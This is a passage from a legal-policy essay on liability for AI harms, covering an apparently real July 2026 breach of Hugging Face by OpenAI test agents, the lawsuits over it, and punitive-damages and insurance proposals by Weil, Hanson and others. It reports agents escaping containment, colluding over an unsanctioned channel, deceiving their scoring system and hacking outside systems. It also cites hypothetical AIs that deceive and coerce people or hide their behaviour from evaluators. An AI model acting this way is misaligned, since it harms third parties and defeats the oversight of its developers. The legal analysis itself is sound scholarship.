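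If the broker is bankrupt, how much the warehouse company can recover depends on the state. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the whole $320,000 from the developer, which can then ask the company that fine-tuned the model to contribute. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer pays $80,000, the company that fine-tuned the model pays $40,000, and the warehouse company cannot recover the other $200,000. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses, but limits each defendant to its own share for harm such as pain and distress.

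Product liability is harsher on defendants, because everyone in the chain of sale can be liable for the full damages whether or not they were careless. The Assembly committee's staff thought courts might apply it to some AI if they decide the AI is a product, which would help victims but could limit innovation. Some plaintiffs already sue on this basis. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) claims strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence on both grounds.

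Jurors can divide responsibility between a strictly liable defendant and a careless one, even though they have to compare a risk with a fault. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping trolley broke and injured a customer. The jury put 80% of the responsibility on the shop, which had been negligent, and 20% on the trolley's maker, which was liable only because the product was defective. California's supreme court let that division stand.

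Nobody can assign a share of the fault to the AI agent, because the California section preserves evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity", and software is not a legal person. If jurors could assign 40% of the fault to the agent, a victim in a state where each defendant pays only its own share would lose 40% of the award, because the agent has no money.

### The Hugging Face breach

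The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test because one company built the agents, ran them and set their working conditions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards when the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then reached Hugging Face's. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The review found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had communicated through an unsanctioned channel and put much of their effort into deceiving the system that scored the test. About 700 of them took part in the attack, a figure ABC News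 also reports in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

In a negligence claim, a judge would easily find that a company testing hacking agents owes a duty of care to the owners of other computers. There is also good evidence that OpenAI was careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* traced the behaviour to more than two months before the breach. Both articles relied on OpenAI's own account. The outside reviewers could add little about those months because OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

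OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails OpenAI uses for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This could matter a great deal at a trial. It bears on the Hand formula because using a precaution that a company already owns is usually little burden. OpenAI could answer that blocking a model from hacking would spoil a test of its hacking ability, but a system that only alerts staff need not interfere with the test. The heading also helps to prove causation, because it suggests that the missing precaution would have made a difference if someone had acted on the alert in time.

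Scope of liability should not be an obstacle either. Hacking agents are contained because they might hack someone outside, which is what these agents did. Section 1714.46 would let OpenAI present the agents' use of a previously unknown vulnerability as evidence on foreseeability. But a court that followed the Alaska judges would reply that OpenAI did not need to foresee the details.

The claim is weaker on damages. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court held that local businesses could not recover in negligence for income they lost because of a gas leak that had neither injured them nor damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that agents that got into its systems damaged its property, but courts have not settled whether data count as property.

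**Abnormal danger.** OpenAI was testing AI agents that can hack, with their safeguards reduced, and very few companies do that. Posner's rule that manufacturers do not carry on the dangerous activity would not help OpenAI, because it ran the tests itself. The plaintiff's main difficulty would be showing that reasonable care could not remove the risk. Evidence that ordinary guardrails would have caught the agents supports a negligence claim, but it also suggests that careful testing is fairly safe, as Posner thought careful transport of acrylonitrile was. The case for strict liability would be stronger if OpenAI could show that it had taken every sensible precaution and the agents had escaped anyway. In a state that follows the third *Restatement*, the plaintiff would also have to argue that a breach of computer systems is physical harm.

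If a court did apply strict liability, it would not have to define autonomy. The danger of testing hacking agents is that they will hack strangers, and this breach fits that description whether or not a person approved any step. The description would not cover some other accidents in the same tests, such as an agent wiping records it had permission to use.

The agents' conduct easily meets the human-conduct test in Rhode Island's failed bill H 8052, because a person who broke into Hugging Face's systems would have committed a crime. But the plaintiff would also have to show that the user did not cause that conduct by negligence, and OpenAI was both the user and the developer. Read literally, the bill would let OpenAI defeat the strict liability claim by showing that it had run its own tests negligently.

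Hugging Face could bring both negligence and strict liability claims, and a jury that found OpenAI careless would award damages for negligence. But if the evidence about OpenAI's care were evenly balanced, Hugging Face would lose both claims, because it would not have proved that OpenAI was careless, as negligence requires, or that OpenAI, as the user, was careful, as the strict claim requires. A court could close this gap by reading "user" to mean someone other than the developer, and legislators who revive the bill should put that definition in the text.

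The rules for catastrophic harm in the ARCH Act, a model bill, would not apply to the breach, because nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a failure of critical infrastructure, and no published estimate of the loss comes near $1 billion. Hugging Face could instead rely on the bill's separate clause declaring the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. OpenAI's tests on an unreleased model are easier to describe as development than a customer's use of a finished product would be. If the court accepted that the clause covers smaller harms, Hugging Face would no longer have to show that testing remains dangerous even when done carefully, which is the hardest part of its argument under the ordinary rule.

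### The lawsuits over the breach

The first suit came from an organisation that the agents had not attacked. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's computer-crime statute, and is seeking an injunction instead of damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

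LASST claims as its loss the staff time it had to divert from other work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. This claim has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which California's supreme court allowed an organisation to sue under the Unfair Competition Law after it had spent staff time responding to a practice it considered unlawful, as long as the time was not spent on the lawsuit itself.

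Proving the computer-crime claim may be harder, because the statute applies to someone who "knowingly" gains or causes access without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's argument that section 1714.46 makes OpenAI responsible as "both the developer and deployer". The section stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but it does not satisfy the knowledge requirement if no employee knew. LASST therefore also alleges that employees or officers knew or were wilfully blind. Under the Rhode Island bill, a court would have presumed that the agents themselves had the guilty knowledge. California has no such presumption, and the Assembly committee's staff left open how claims that require intent would work when an AI caused the harm.

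California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. On public nuisance, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This comparison resembles those in the Hand formula and the second *Restatement*'s sixth factor. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. By 17 November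 no court had ruled on the claims.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 from each of two named defendants for each violation. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Courts can find more violations, for example by counting each misleading statement separately, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), described changing OpenAI's business practices as the suit's main aim.

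An injunction raises the problem of definition more directly than damages do, because the company must be able to tell in advance what the order forbids. LASST's request partly avoids this by describing a result. It would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, or causing such access, without authorisation. That wording does not depend on whether an agent is autonomous, but it adds little to existing criminal law. An order to stop unsafe testing would have to specify which tests are unsafe. A court would find it still harder to define the order sought by the non-profits that sued five AI companies on 12 November, which want to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

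Neither LASST nor the attorney general has asked for damages under the rule on abnormally dangerous activities. Hugging Face is the company best placed to do so, but it had not sued by the end of September. Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico, reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. He had instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. If OpenAI settles privately, it will have paid something for the breach, but other developers will not learn whether a careful company would also have had to pay.

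## Punitive damages for near misses

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI and won, it would recover its own losses from the breach, but nothing for the worse damage that such agents might have done elsewhere. Compensation also would not deter a developer enough if, as in Ramakrishnan's example, the worst harm would cost far more than the developer owns.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only one ten-thousandth of its assets, or $500,000. Doubling the damages for the catastrophe would not raise that expected payment, since the developer could not pay the original award.

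In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil described three kinds of harm that compensation cannot reach. After human extinction nobody is left to sue. Some lesser disasters would stop the courts from working. Others, such as an accident that kills a million people, would leave the courts open but bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. (Extinction is beyond commercial insurance altogether, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes.)

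Weil would have courts award punitive damages for these risks before a catastrophe happens, in smaller cases that share their cause. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants fall ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million per participant, to the $10 million in compensation. He reasons that whoever deployed the system could not have been confident that its failure would be so limited. He was still presenting the idea in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

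### Weil's formula

The trial participants all suffered the same injury for the same reason, so they can share the punitive damages equally. For other cases, Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the defendant's conduct, meaning the chance of each catastrophe multiplied by its size.
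- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected harm from the same conduct that courts can compensate.
- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk.
- EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harm.

If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

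Take the developer with the $1 billion risk, and suppose that its model harmed two people before the developer withdrew it. Plaintiff A lost $10 million when the model deceived her staff to get money for a task. Plaintiff B lost $40 million when it made an engineering mistake. Experts put the elasticity at 1 for A, because a developer that had made the model honest would have greatly reduced the larger danger too, and at 0.25 for B. CT is $50 million. Weighted by the size of each loss, the average elasticity is (10 × 1 + 40 × 0.25) / 50 = 0.4. The awards are:

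A: $1 billion × (10 / 50) × (1 / 0.4) = $500 million

B: $1 billion × (40 / 50) × (0.25 / 0.4) = $500 million

The two awards add up to N, so the developer pays for the whole risk. Plaintiff A lost a quarter as much as B but receives the same award because her injury is more closely connected to the catastrophe. Weil doesn't say how to weight the average, but it has to be weighted by size of loss. A simple average of the two elasticities, 0.625, would give each plaintiff $320 million and leave $360 million of the risk unpaid.

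The elasticity is hard to determine because it depends on which precaution the jurors imagine. A list of permitted servers would have kept the freight broker's agent out of the warehouse company's database but left the underlying model as dangerous as before, so the elasticity would be close to zero. Training the model not to use passwords that nobody gave it might have prevented the same accident and reduced a larger risk as well, so the elasticity could be substantial. Weil seems to mean the most cost-effective precaution, in which case jurors must first work out which one that was.

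Weil also describes CT in two ways that can produce very different awards. He defines it as *expected* harm, which is a forecast from before the accident, but then says to estimate it by adding up the harm the system has actually done. The two methods give the same figure if the model was certain to cause about $50 million of ordinary harm. Suppose instead that there was only a 10% chance of the two accidents and otherwise nobody would have been hurt. If jurors use the actual harm, the developer pays $1 billion in one case out of ten, so at release it expects to pay $100 million for a $1 billion risk. If they use the forecast, CT is only $5 million and each award rises to $5 billion. The developer then expects to pay 10% of $10 billion, which is the full $1 billion, so only the forecast gives it the incentive that Weil wants.

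The law on wrongful death creates a separate difficulty for N. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Sudden, painless human extinction would leave no relatives, so a court applying the rule literally would set damages at zero. Weil doubts that any judge who accepted the rest of his argument would do this, but he would still like legislatures to change the rule.

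### Hanson's eight conditions

Weil was not the first to suggest charging for near misses. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed it in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control before they notice anything wrong. Hanson worries about this less than some people do, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. He expects many failures to resemble the catastrophe without reaching it, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and gets caught. He would make owners strictly liable for these, and make them pay more the closer the failure came:

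D = (M + H) × F^k

D is the total damages, H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero and F is a multiplier greater than 1. A legislature would choose M and F. The exponent k (Hanson calls it N) counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it was "agentic"
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
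- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

If M + H is $10 million and F is 4, three conditions give damages of 4 × 4 × 4 × $10 million, or $640 million. A fourth raises them to $2.56 billion. All eight would give about $655 billion.

If the fourth condition is "agentic", $1.92 billion of the award depends on whether that word applies, and Hanson does not define it. The developer might say that the model only answered questions and the customer's scaffolding turned the answers into actions. A prosecutor enforcing a definition-based ban would face the same argument. Under Hanson's formula, however, meeting the definition multiplies the damages but doesn't make the product illegal. His fifth condition also makes negligence relevant under a strict-liability rule, since a jury that found the monitoring negligent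 would quadruple the award.

The fixed sum M makes a near miss expensive even if it hurt hardly anyone, so a legislature would have to set it carefully. In the fitness-class incident, the harm was one place on a waiting list, but a jury might find that the agent was agentic and had taken something that belonged to someone else. With those findings, the damages would be $160 million if M were $10 million, and $160,000 if M were $10,000. Even with the smaller M, a failure that met all eight conditions and did almost no damage would cost $655 million. The smaller M seems much more sensible.

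Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil thinks it would limit that discretion only a little, because several of its eight conditions are matters of degree. He also sees no good reason to weight all eight equally. He does not oppose formulas in general, and says a legislature could write one into a statute if its terms were easy enough to estimate.

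### Grades instead of a line

Weil's formula does not include agency, but evaluators would use similar properties as evidence for N. He suggests that experts identify possible routes to a catastrophe and, for each one, estimate the probability that the system could take it and the probability that it would if it could. They would also look for general signs of danger, including long-term goals, resistance to shutdown, power-seeking and the ability to modify itself. Self-modification is also one of the "precursor characteristics" in Sanders and Casar's bill, so it would help to make a system illegal under the bill and more expensive under Weil's proposal.

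Graded evidence has an advantage in borderline cases. Suppose proof of long-term goals would raise the experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, doubling N from $500 million to $1 billion. Jurors who are only half persuaded can settle on $750 million. They don't have to decide how many days ahead a system must plan before its goals count as long-term, and a developer gains little from shortening the plans by an hour. Under Hanson's formula, the same jurors would have to choose between $640 million and $2.56 billion. A legislature could, however, let them count half a condition, which would give $1.28 billion.

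A definition is easier to apply to systems that are far from any line. A court can see at once that a spam filter is not superintelligent, which ends the case under a ban. Estimating N, however, requires a probability of catastrophe, and qualified people disagree enormously about it. If one expert puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million, N is either $1 billion or $1 million. Jurors who decided to split the difference could arrive at about $500 million by taking the ordinary average, or about $32 million by taking the midpoint in orders of magnitude.

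A developer will also have a reason to game the tests once they affect the damages it owes. It could train a model not to resist shutdown when an evaluator is watching, much as it might redesign a product to escape a statutory definition. Weil's formula discourages this only if the experts can tell a safer model from one that merely does better in tests.

### Malice, recklessness and fair notice

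Most US states require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which fits badly with strict liability. A plaintiff could win compensation without showing that the developer was careless, but would have to prove something worse than carelessness to collect punitive damages for the uninsurable risk. A developer that took ordinary precautions would therefore not owe the damages that Weil designed to address catastrophes.

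Weil thinks courts could treat the training of some AI systems as abnormally dangerous without much change to the law, even if they are unlikely to do so soon. He expects far more resistance to dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, partly because a court could hardly drop it for AI alone. A state legislature could remove it by statute. Punitive awards would still have to satisfy the due process clause of the US Constitution, which the Supreme Court has used to strike down some as grossly excessive.

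The most helpful decision for Weil is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). An oil and gas company had used a worthless deed to challenge another company's title to drilling rights, though it knew the title was good. The victim's actual loss was $19,000, and a West Virginia jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. The Court upheld the award. Justice Stevens reasoned in the main opinion that the scheme could have cost the victim millions of dollars in royalties had it worked. He borrowed an example from the West Virginia courts, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, but a jury may award far more than $10 to teach him a lesson.

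The man with the gun is exactly the kind of near miss Weil means. But he was reckless and the oil company acted in bad faith, so the case does not support punishing a developer that was merely unlucky. Only two other justices joined Stevens's opinion in full.

Three years later, in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court struck down a punitive award as excessive for the first time. BMW had sold an Alabama doctor, Ira Gore, a repainted car as new. The repainting reduced the car's value by about $4,000. The Alabama courts had approved $2 million in punitive damages, 500 times the loss. The Supreme Court said a defendant must have fair notice of how severe a penalty may be. It told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and how it compares with civil penalties for similar conduct.

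A near-miss award would probably do badly on all three. The developer may have done nothing reprehensible, especially under strict liability. The awards to A and B are 50 and 12.5 times their losses, and Weil's trial participants would receive 200 times theirs. These awards would also be far larger than the civil penalties that California's attorney general is seeking over the Hugging Face breach. A legislature could improve the comparison by authorising larger penalties for dangerous AI development, but it would then have to define the conduct they cover.

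### Single-digit ratios

*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the ratio of punitive damages to compensation more important. A jury had punished a car insurer for refusing to settle a claim against a customer, and Utah's supreme court upheld $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award, saying that few awards above a single-digit ratio will satisfy due process and that more than four times the compensation might be close to the limit. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court's Recent Bombshell Punitive Damages Decision* points out that the Court suggested an even lower ratio, mentioning 1 to 1, where the compensation is already "substantial".

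These limits would change the earlier example as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Highest ratio allowed | Punitive award to A | Punitive award to B | Total | Share of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 9 to 1 | 90 | 360 | 450 | 45% |
| 4 to 1 | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |
| 1 to 1 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 5% |

The limits reduce the total and also cancel the effect of the elasticities. B receives four times as much as A at every ratio because the limit scales with the loss. A developer that wanted to reduce its punitive damages would therefore worry more about engineering mistakes than about deception.

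The single-digit rule has exceptions. A few months after *State Farm*, in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), Judge Posner upheld punitive damages of $186,000 for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, about 37 times the $5,000 each received in compensation. Posner thought that a higher ratio made sense where the injury was small and the wrongdoer might often escape a lawsuit. Weil's proposal would need a much wider exception, because the motel had rented out rooms it knew were infested, and a $10 million loss like A's is not small.

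### Harm to people outside the case

A plaintiff could try to satisfy the ratio by comparing the award with the potential harm rather than the actual harm. A $500 million award is tiny compared with a possible loss of $10 trillion. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) probably rules out this argument. The widow of an Oregon smoker had won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked jurors to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a defendant "for injury that it inflicts upon nonparties" (quoted in Colby 2008). It also explained that potential harm in its earlier cases had meant potential harm to the plaintiff.

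Plaintiff A's own share of the danger is very small. US regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of her death adds $1,000 to her $10 million loss. Even if a judge ignored the odds and counted the full value of her life, the base for the punitive ratio would only double to $20 million. At 9 to 1, she could receive $180 million in punitive damages.

Weil could reply that *Williams* concerned people who had been hurt, whereas N measures a risk that never became an injury. That is a fair distinction, but it seems odd for the Constitution to stop a jury from punishing a company for strangers' real deaths while letting the jury punish it for deaths that did not happen. The Court said that jurors may treat conduct as more reprehensible because it risked harm to many people, so a jury could hear evidence about a possible catastrophe and let it influence the award. Weil's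 formula goes further, because it adds up the risk to everybody and divides the total among the plaintiffs.

He hopes a statute would help by putting developers on notice. Notice would answer the complaint in *BMW v. Gore* about unexpected penalties, but it would not fully answer *Williams*, where the Court also worried that a defendant cannot defend itself against people who are absent from the trial. A developer in a near-miss case could at least bring its own experts to dispute N. Courts might find that sufficient, but none has ruled on the question.

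### Who should receive the money

The economic argument for Weil's approach comes from A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's article *Punitive Damages* (1998). They propose that a defendant who sometimes escapes liability should pay more when a court does hold it liable. If H is the harm and p is the probability that the defendant will have to pay for it, total damages should be H / p, of which H is compensation and the rest is punitive. For harm of $1 million and a one in five chance of paying, total damages are $5 million, of which $4 million is punitive. Malice doesn't matter in itself, so a defendant who is certain to pay would owe no punitive damages, however badly it behaved.

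The rule doesn't work directly for extinction, because p is zero and no multiplier is large enough. Weil keeps the rule's purpose of making expected payments equal expected harm, but has the developer pay after a different accident. His proposal goes further than Polinsky and Shavell's, because the developer pays extra for harm that never occurred rather than for harm it did to people who never sued. Courts have not adopted even the more modest rule, and Weil told AXRP that he would not count on them to adopt his, since they had ignored two more prestigious scholars. He added that law and economics is only one view of what punitive damages are for. Many lawyers think they should express society's disapproval, which makes them strange to impose on someone who was not at fault.

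Neither approach explains why A should receive $510 million for a $10 million loss. The law professor Catherine Sharkey offers a partial answer in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003). She argues that large punitive awards often compensate, crudely, for harm to people outside the case. She would separate this compensation from punishment, call it societal damages, and pay it to the other victims or to a fund for them. At the time, eight states already sent part of each punitive award to a public fund.

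Sharkey read *State Farm* as mainly a limit on punishing conduct in other states, which would leave room for a state to collect damages for harm to its own residents. *Williams*, decided four years later, makes it harder to collect them as punitive damages. Sharkey (2021), in *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages*, suggests that recognising the new category of societal damages would greatly change how courts review awards for excess. Limits on punishment need not apply to damages that aren't meant to punish.

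Societal damages would suit some AI harms well, such as those from a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly harmful advice. They fit near misses less well, because the absent victims in Weil's proposal, unlike those in Sharkey's, have not suffered losses. Legislators could still send the money to a public fund, and Weil and Hanson both lean that way. Weil has suggested that plaintiffs should perhaps not receive all of the punitive damages. In a note added to his post in June 2024, Hanson says that most of the money should go to a "much more diffuse recipient". (He writes that victims should receive not much more than D, but D is the whole award, so he presumably meant H.) The more of the award the state keeps, the more the award resembles a fine, and Sharkey lists the constitutional ban on excessive fines among the challenges facing such schemes.

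### Catastrophes without smaller warnings

Everything so far assumes that a dangerous system will first do some smaller harm that someone can sue over. But a very capable system might never produce a near miss. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried about such systems either behaving well or doing something terrible and getting away with it.

Weil expects some dangerous systems to reveal themselves early. The one that ran the clinical trial might have no reason to avoid detection once it had its results. Another might defraud people to gain resources and take over its server before somebody shuts it down. He says the scheme can work with few such cases, as long as each dangerous system is very likely to cause one before it causes a catastrophe. If the rule is announced in advance, as he recommends, it might work even if nobody ever has to pay punitive damages.

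The expected payment still depends on that probability. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a near miss required total punitive damages of $10 billion, about the most that Weil thinks insurers now cover. With a 1% chance, the award would have to be $100 billion. If the developer and its insurer can pay only $10 billion, the developer expects to lose $100 million for a risk of $1 billion. If near misses are rare enough, punitive damages therefore run into the same problem they were meant to solve.

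In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) makes the same concession as in his debate with van der Merwe and colleagues. He doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect catastrophes without earlier near misses, but nobody has good evidence about how often near misses would come first. Where near misses are unlikely, he would use other policies.

### Hiding the symptoms

Developers could also make near misses rarer without making catastrophes any less likely. Weil imagines a developer whose pre-release tests show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals the developer did not intend. The developer could delay the release until researchers find a real solution, or it could train away the particular bad behaviour that the tests revealed. The second option is cheap but almost certainly leaves the underlying problem in place.

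The formula is supposed to make this unprofitable. A developer that reduces small accidents without changing N saves on compensation, but the same N is then divided among fewer accidents, so each one costs more. Weil says expected punitive damages would stay the same unless the developer eliminated compensable harm altogether.

That is true only if jurors use the forecast version of CT. Suppose the cheap training lowers the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1% but leaves the catastrophe as likely as before. Jurors who add up the actual harm would still award $1 billion after a near miss, so the developer's expected bill would fall from $100 million to $10 million. Jurors who use the forecast would have to work out that the training had made near misses ten times rarer, and then award $100 billion, which the developer could not pay. A firm that hides symptoms well enough therefore benefits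 under either version.

### Asking a jury for N

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts can estimate the connection between a small accident and a catastrophe. He expects their estimates to be erratic and to leave out much of the available information. He also thinks punitive damages would send developers such an unclear signal that they might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety.

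Weil replies that jurors already assign a dollar value to pain and suffering after hearing experts on both sides, and that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on an estimate of its size. He isn't very worried about random jury errors, because developers respond to the average award they expect, and high and low verdicts cancel out if juries have no consistent bias.

Jury errors don't cancel out for a developer that can go bankrupt. Suppose the correct award is $1 billion, but nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $10 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $5 billion in assets and no insurance can pay at most $5 billion, so it expects to pay only $500 million. Uncertainty about N therefore weakens deterrence even when juries are right on average.

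Studies of real juries disagree about how predictable punitive damages are. Sharkey cites one by Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (2002), which found that punitive awards were highly predictable from the compensatory awards in the same cases, and one by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott (1999), which could explain only 1% or 2% of the variation. Even if Eisenberg and colleagues are right, their finding may not apply to near misses. A tiny accident can come from an enormous risk, so jurors who are usually guided by the plaintiff's loss would have to ignore it when they estimate N.

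Hindsight is another problem, and Weil's writings are in tension about it. His case for juries over regulators relies on what the accident reveals. But he defines N as what a reasonable person would have estimated before the accident, using information the developer had or should have had. He says the experts may use the accident to decide which dangers to investigate, but not to raise their estimates of how probable those dangers were. In the AXRP interview he took a middle position, that the failure can show what the developer should have known, as long as jurors don't read too much into it. Most people would find that restraint difficult after a week of testimony about an AI system that had seized control of a server.

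Trout's plan would not depend on juries or near misses. The government would promise to cover developers' liability for uninsurable disasters, and each developer would pay a fee for every large training run. The fee would depend on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, who would earn more for honest and informative answers. A developer would pay for its risk even if its models never caused a smaller accident. But the plan applies only to models above a threshold of effective computing power, which adjusts the raw number of operations for better algorithms. Someone must set this threshold in advance, and a small model with dangerous scaffolding could fall below it.

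### Near misses that injure nobody

A person can sue in tort only for an injury. If an agent copies itself to a stranger's server, tries to reach a power station and fails because of a routine software update, it may have come close to a disaster without harming anyone enough to support a claim. A loss of control confined to a company's own computers, however alarming, has no outside victim who could sue.

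Hanson's fixed sum M doesn't solve this, because his rule adds damages to a harm that some victim has suffered. Whether a developer pays for a close call can therefore depend on luck. Filan gave the example of an air force that accidentally drops a nuclear bomb, which fails to explode and damages a farmer's crops. The farmer has a claim, and Weil's theory could add damages for the explosion that nearly happened. If the bomb had landed on waste ground, nobody could have sued. (Weil was doubtful about this example for another reason, which is that damages may not make a military more careful.)

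His point about expectations helps here, because a developer deciding whether to release a system does not know whether a near miss will hurt someone and must allow for the possibility. This works if injuries are reasonably common among near misses. If only one near miss in twenty injures somebody, the award in that case must be twenty times larger to provide the same incentive, and the limits on ratios and on the developer's ability to pay become a bigger obstacle.

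Criminal law can punish a near miss that injured no one, because the state brings the case rather than a victim. When Filan asked whether criminal law had anything similar to Weil's proposal, Weil mentioned attempted murder, which courts punish with longer sentences than an assault that did the same damage. But attempted murder requires proof of intent to kill. A state that wanted to fine developers for harmless near misses without proving intent would have to specify in a statute which events count. It could list attempts by an AI system to copy itself, resist shutdown or gain access to other computers, but it would then be defining dangerous agency again.

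## Mandatory insurance and the ability to pay

Damages of any kind influence a firm only up to the value of what it owns. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for someone who cannot pay an award in full, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the consequences. A developer worth $10 billion that risks causing a $100 billion loss takes only a tenth of that loss into account.

Suppose this loss has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only $100 million. If leaving its agents unattended creates the whole risk and earns the developer an extra $400 million a year, it will leave them unattended, even though society's expected net loss is $600 million a year. The developer will also reject some worthwhile precautions. It won't spend $200 million a year to halve the risk, because that would prevent $500 million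 of expected harm a year but save the developer only $50 million.

Some frontier developers have market values far above $10 billion. But much of that value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe could wipe out before a court awarded damages.

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance. If the price equaled expected claims, $100 billion of cover would cost this developer $1 billion a year, and nine tenths of that would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear. Shavell showed that a firm concerned only with its average profit would buy no cover. Supporters of AI liability therefore want the law to require insurance.

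### What the insurer can see

Compulsory insurance puts the insurer's capital behind the judgment and makes the developer pay a premium before any harm occurs. Faced with a $1 billion premium for unattended agents that earn $400 million, the developer would stop running them that way. But whether insurance also makes it more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe its precautions and adjust the premium. The precaution that halves the risk would save the developer these amounts each year:

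| Insurance | Insurer can observe the precaution | Insurer cannot observe it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $50 million |
| $50 billion of cover | About $300 million | About $48 million |
| $100 billion of cover | $500 million | Nothing |

If a developer is fully insured and its insurer can observe whether it takes the precaution, the developer takes it because its premium falls by more than the $200 million cost. If the insurer can't observe this, it charges the same premium either way, and the fully insured developer saves nothing by taking the precaution. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $200 million in assets that must buy $1 billion of cover. The company might skimp on safety inspections or staff training if its insurer would not notice.

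The $48 million figure reflects a smaller effect, which *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also analyses. The accident would still bankrupt a developer with $50 billion of cover, but it has already spent $500 million on the premium, so it has slightly less to lose.

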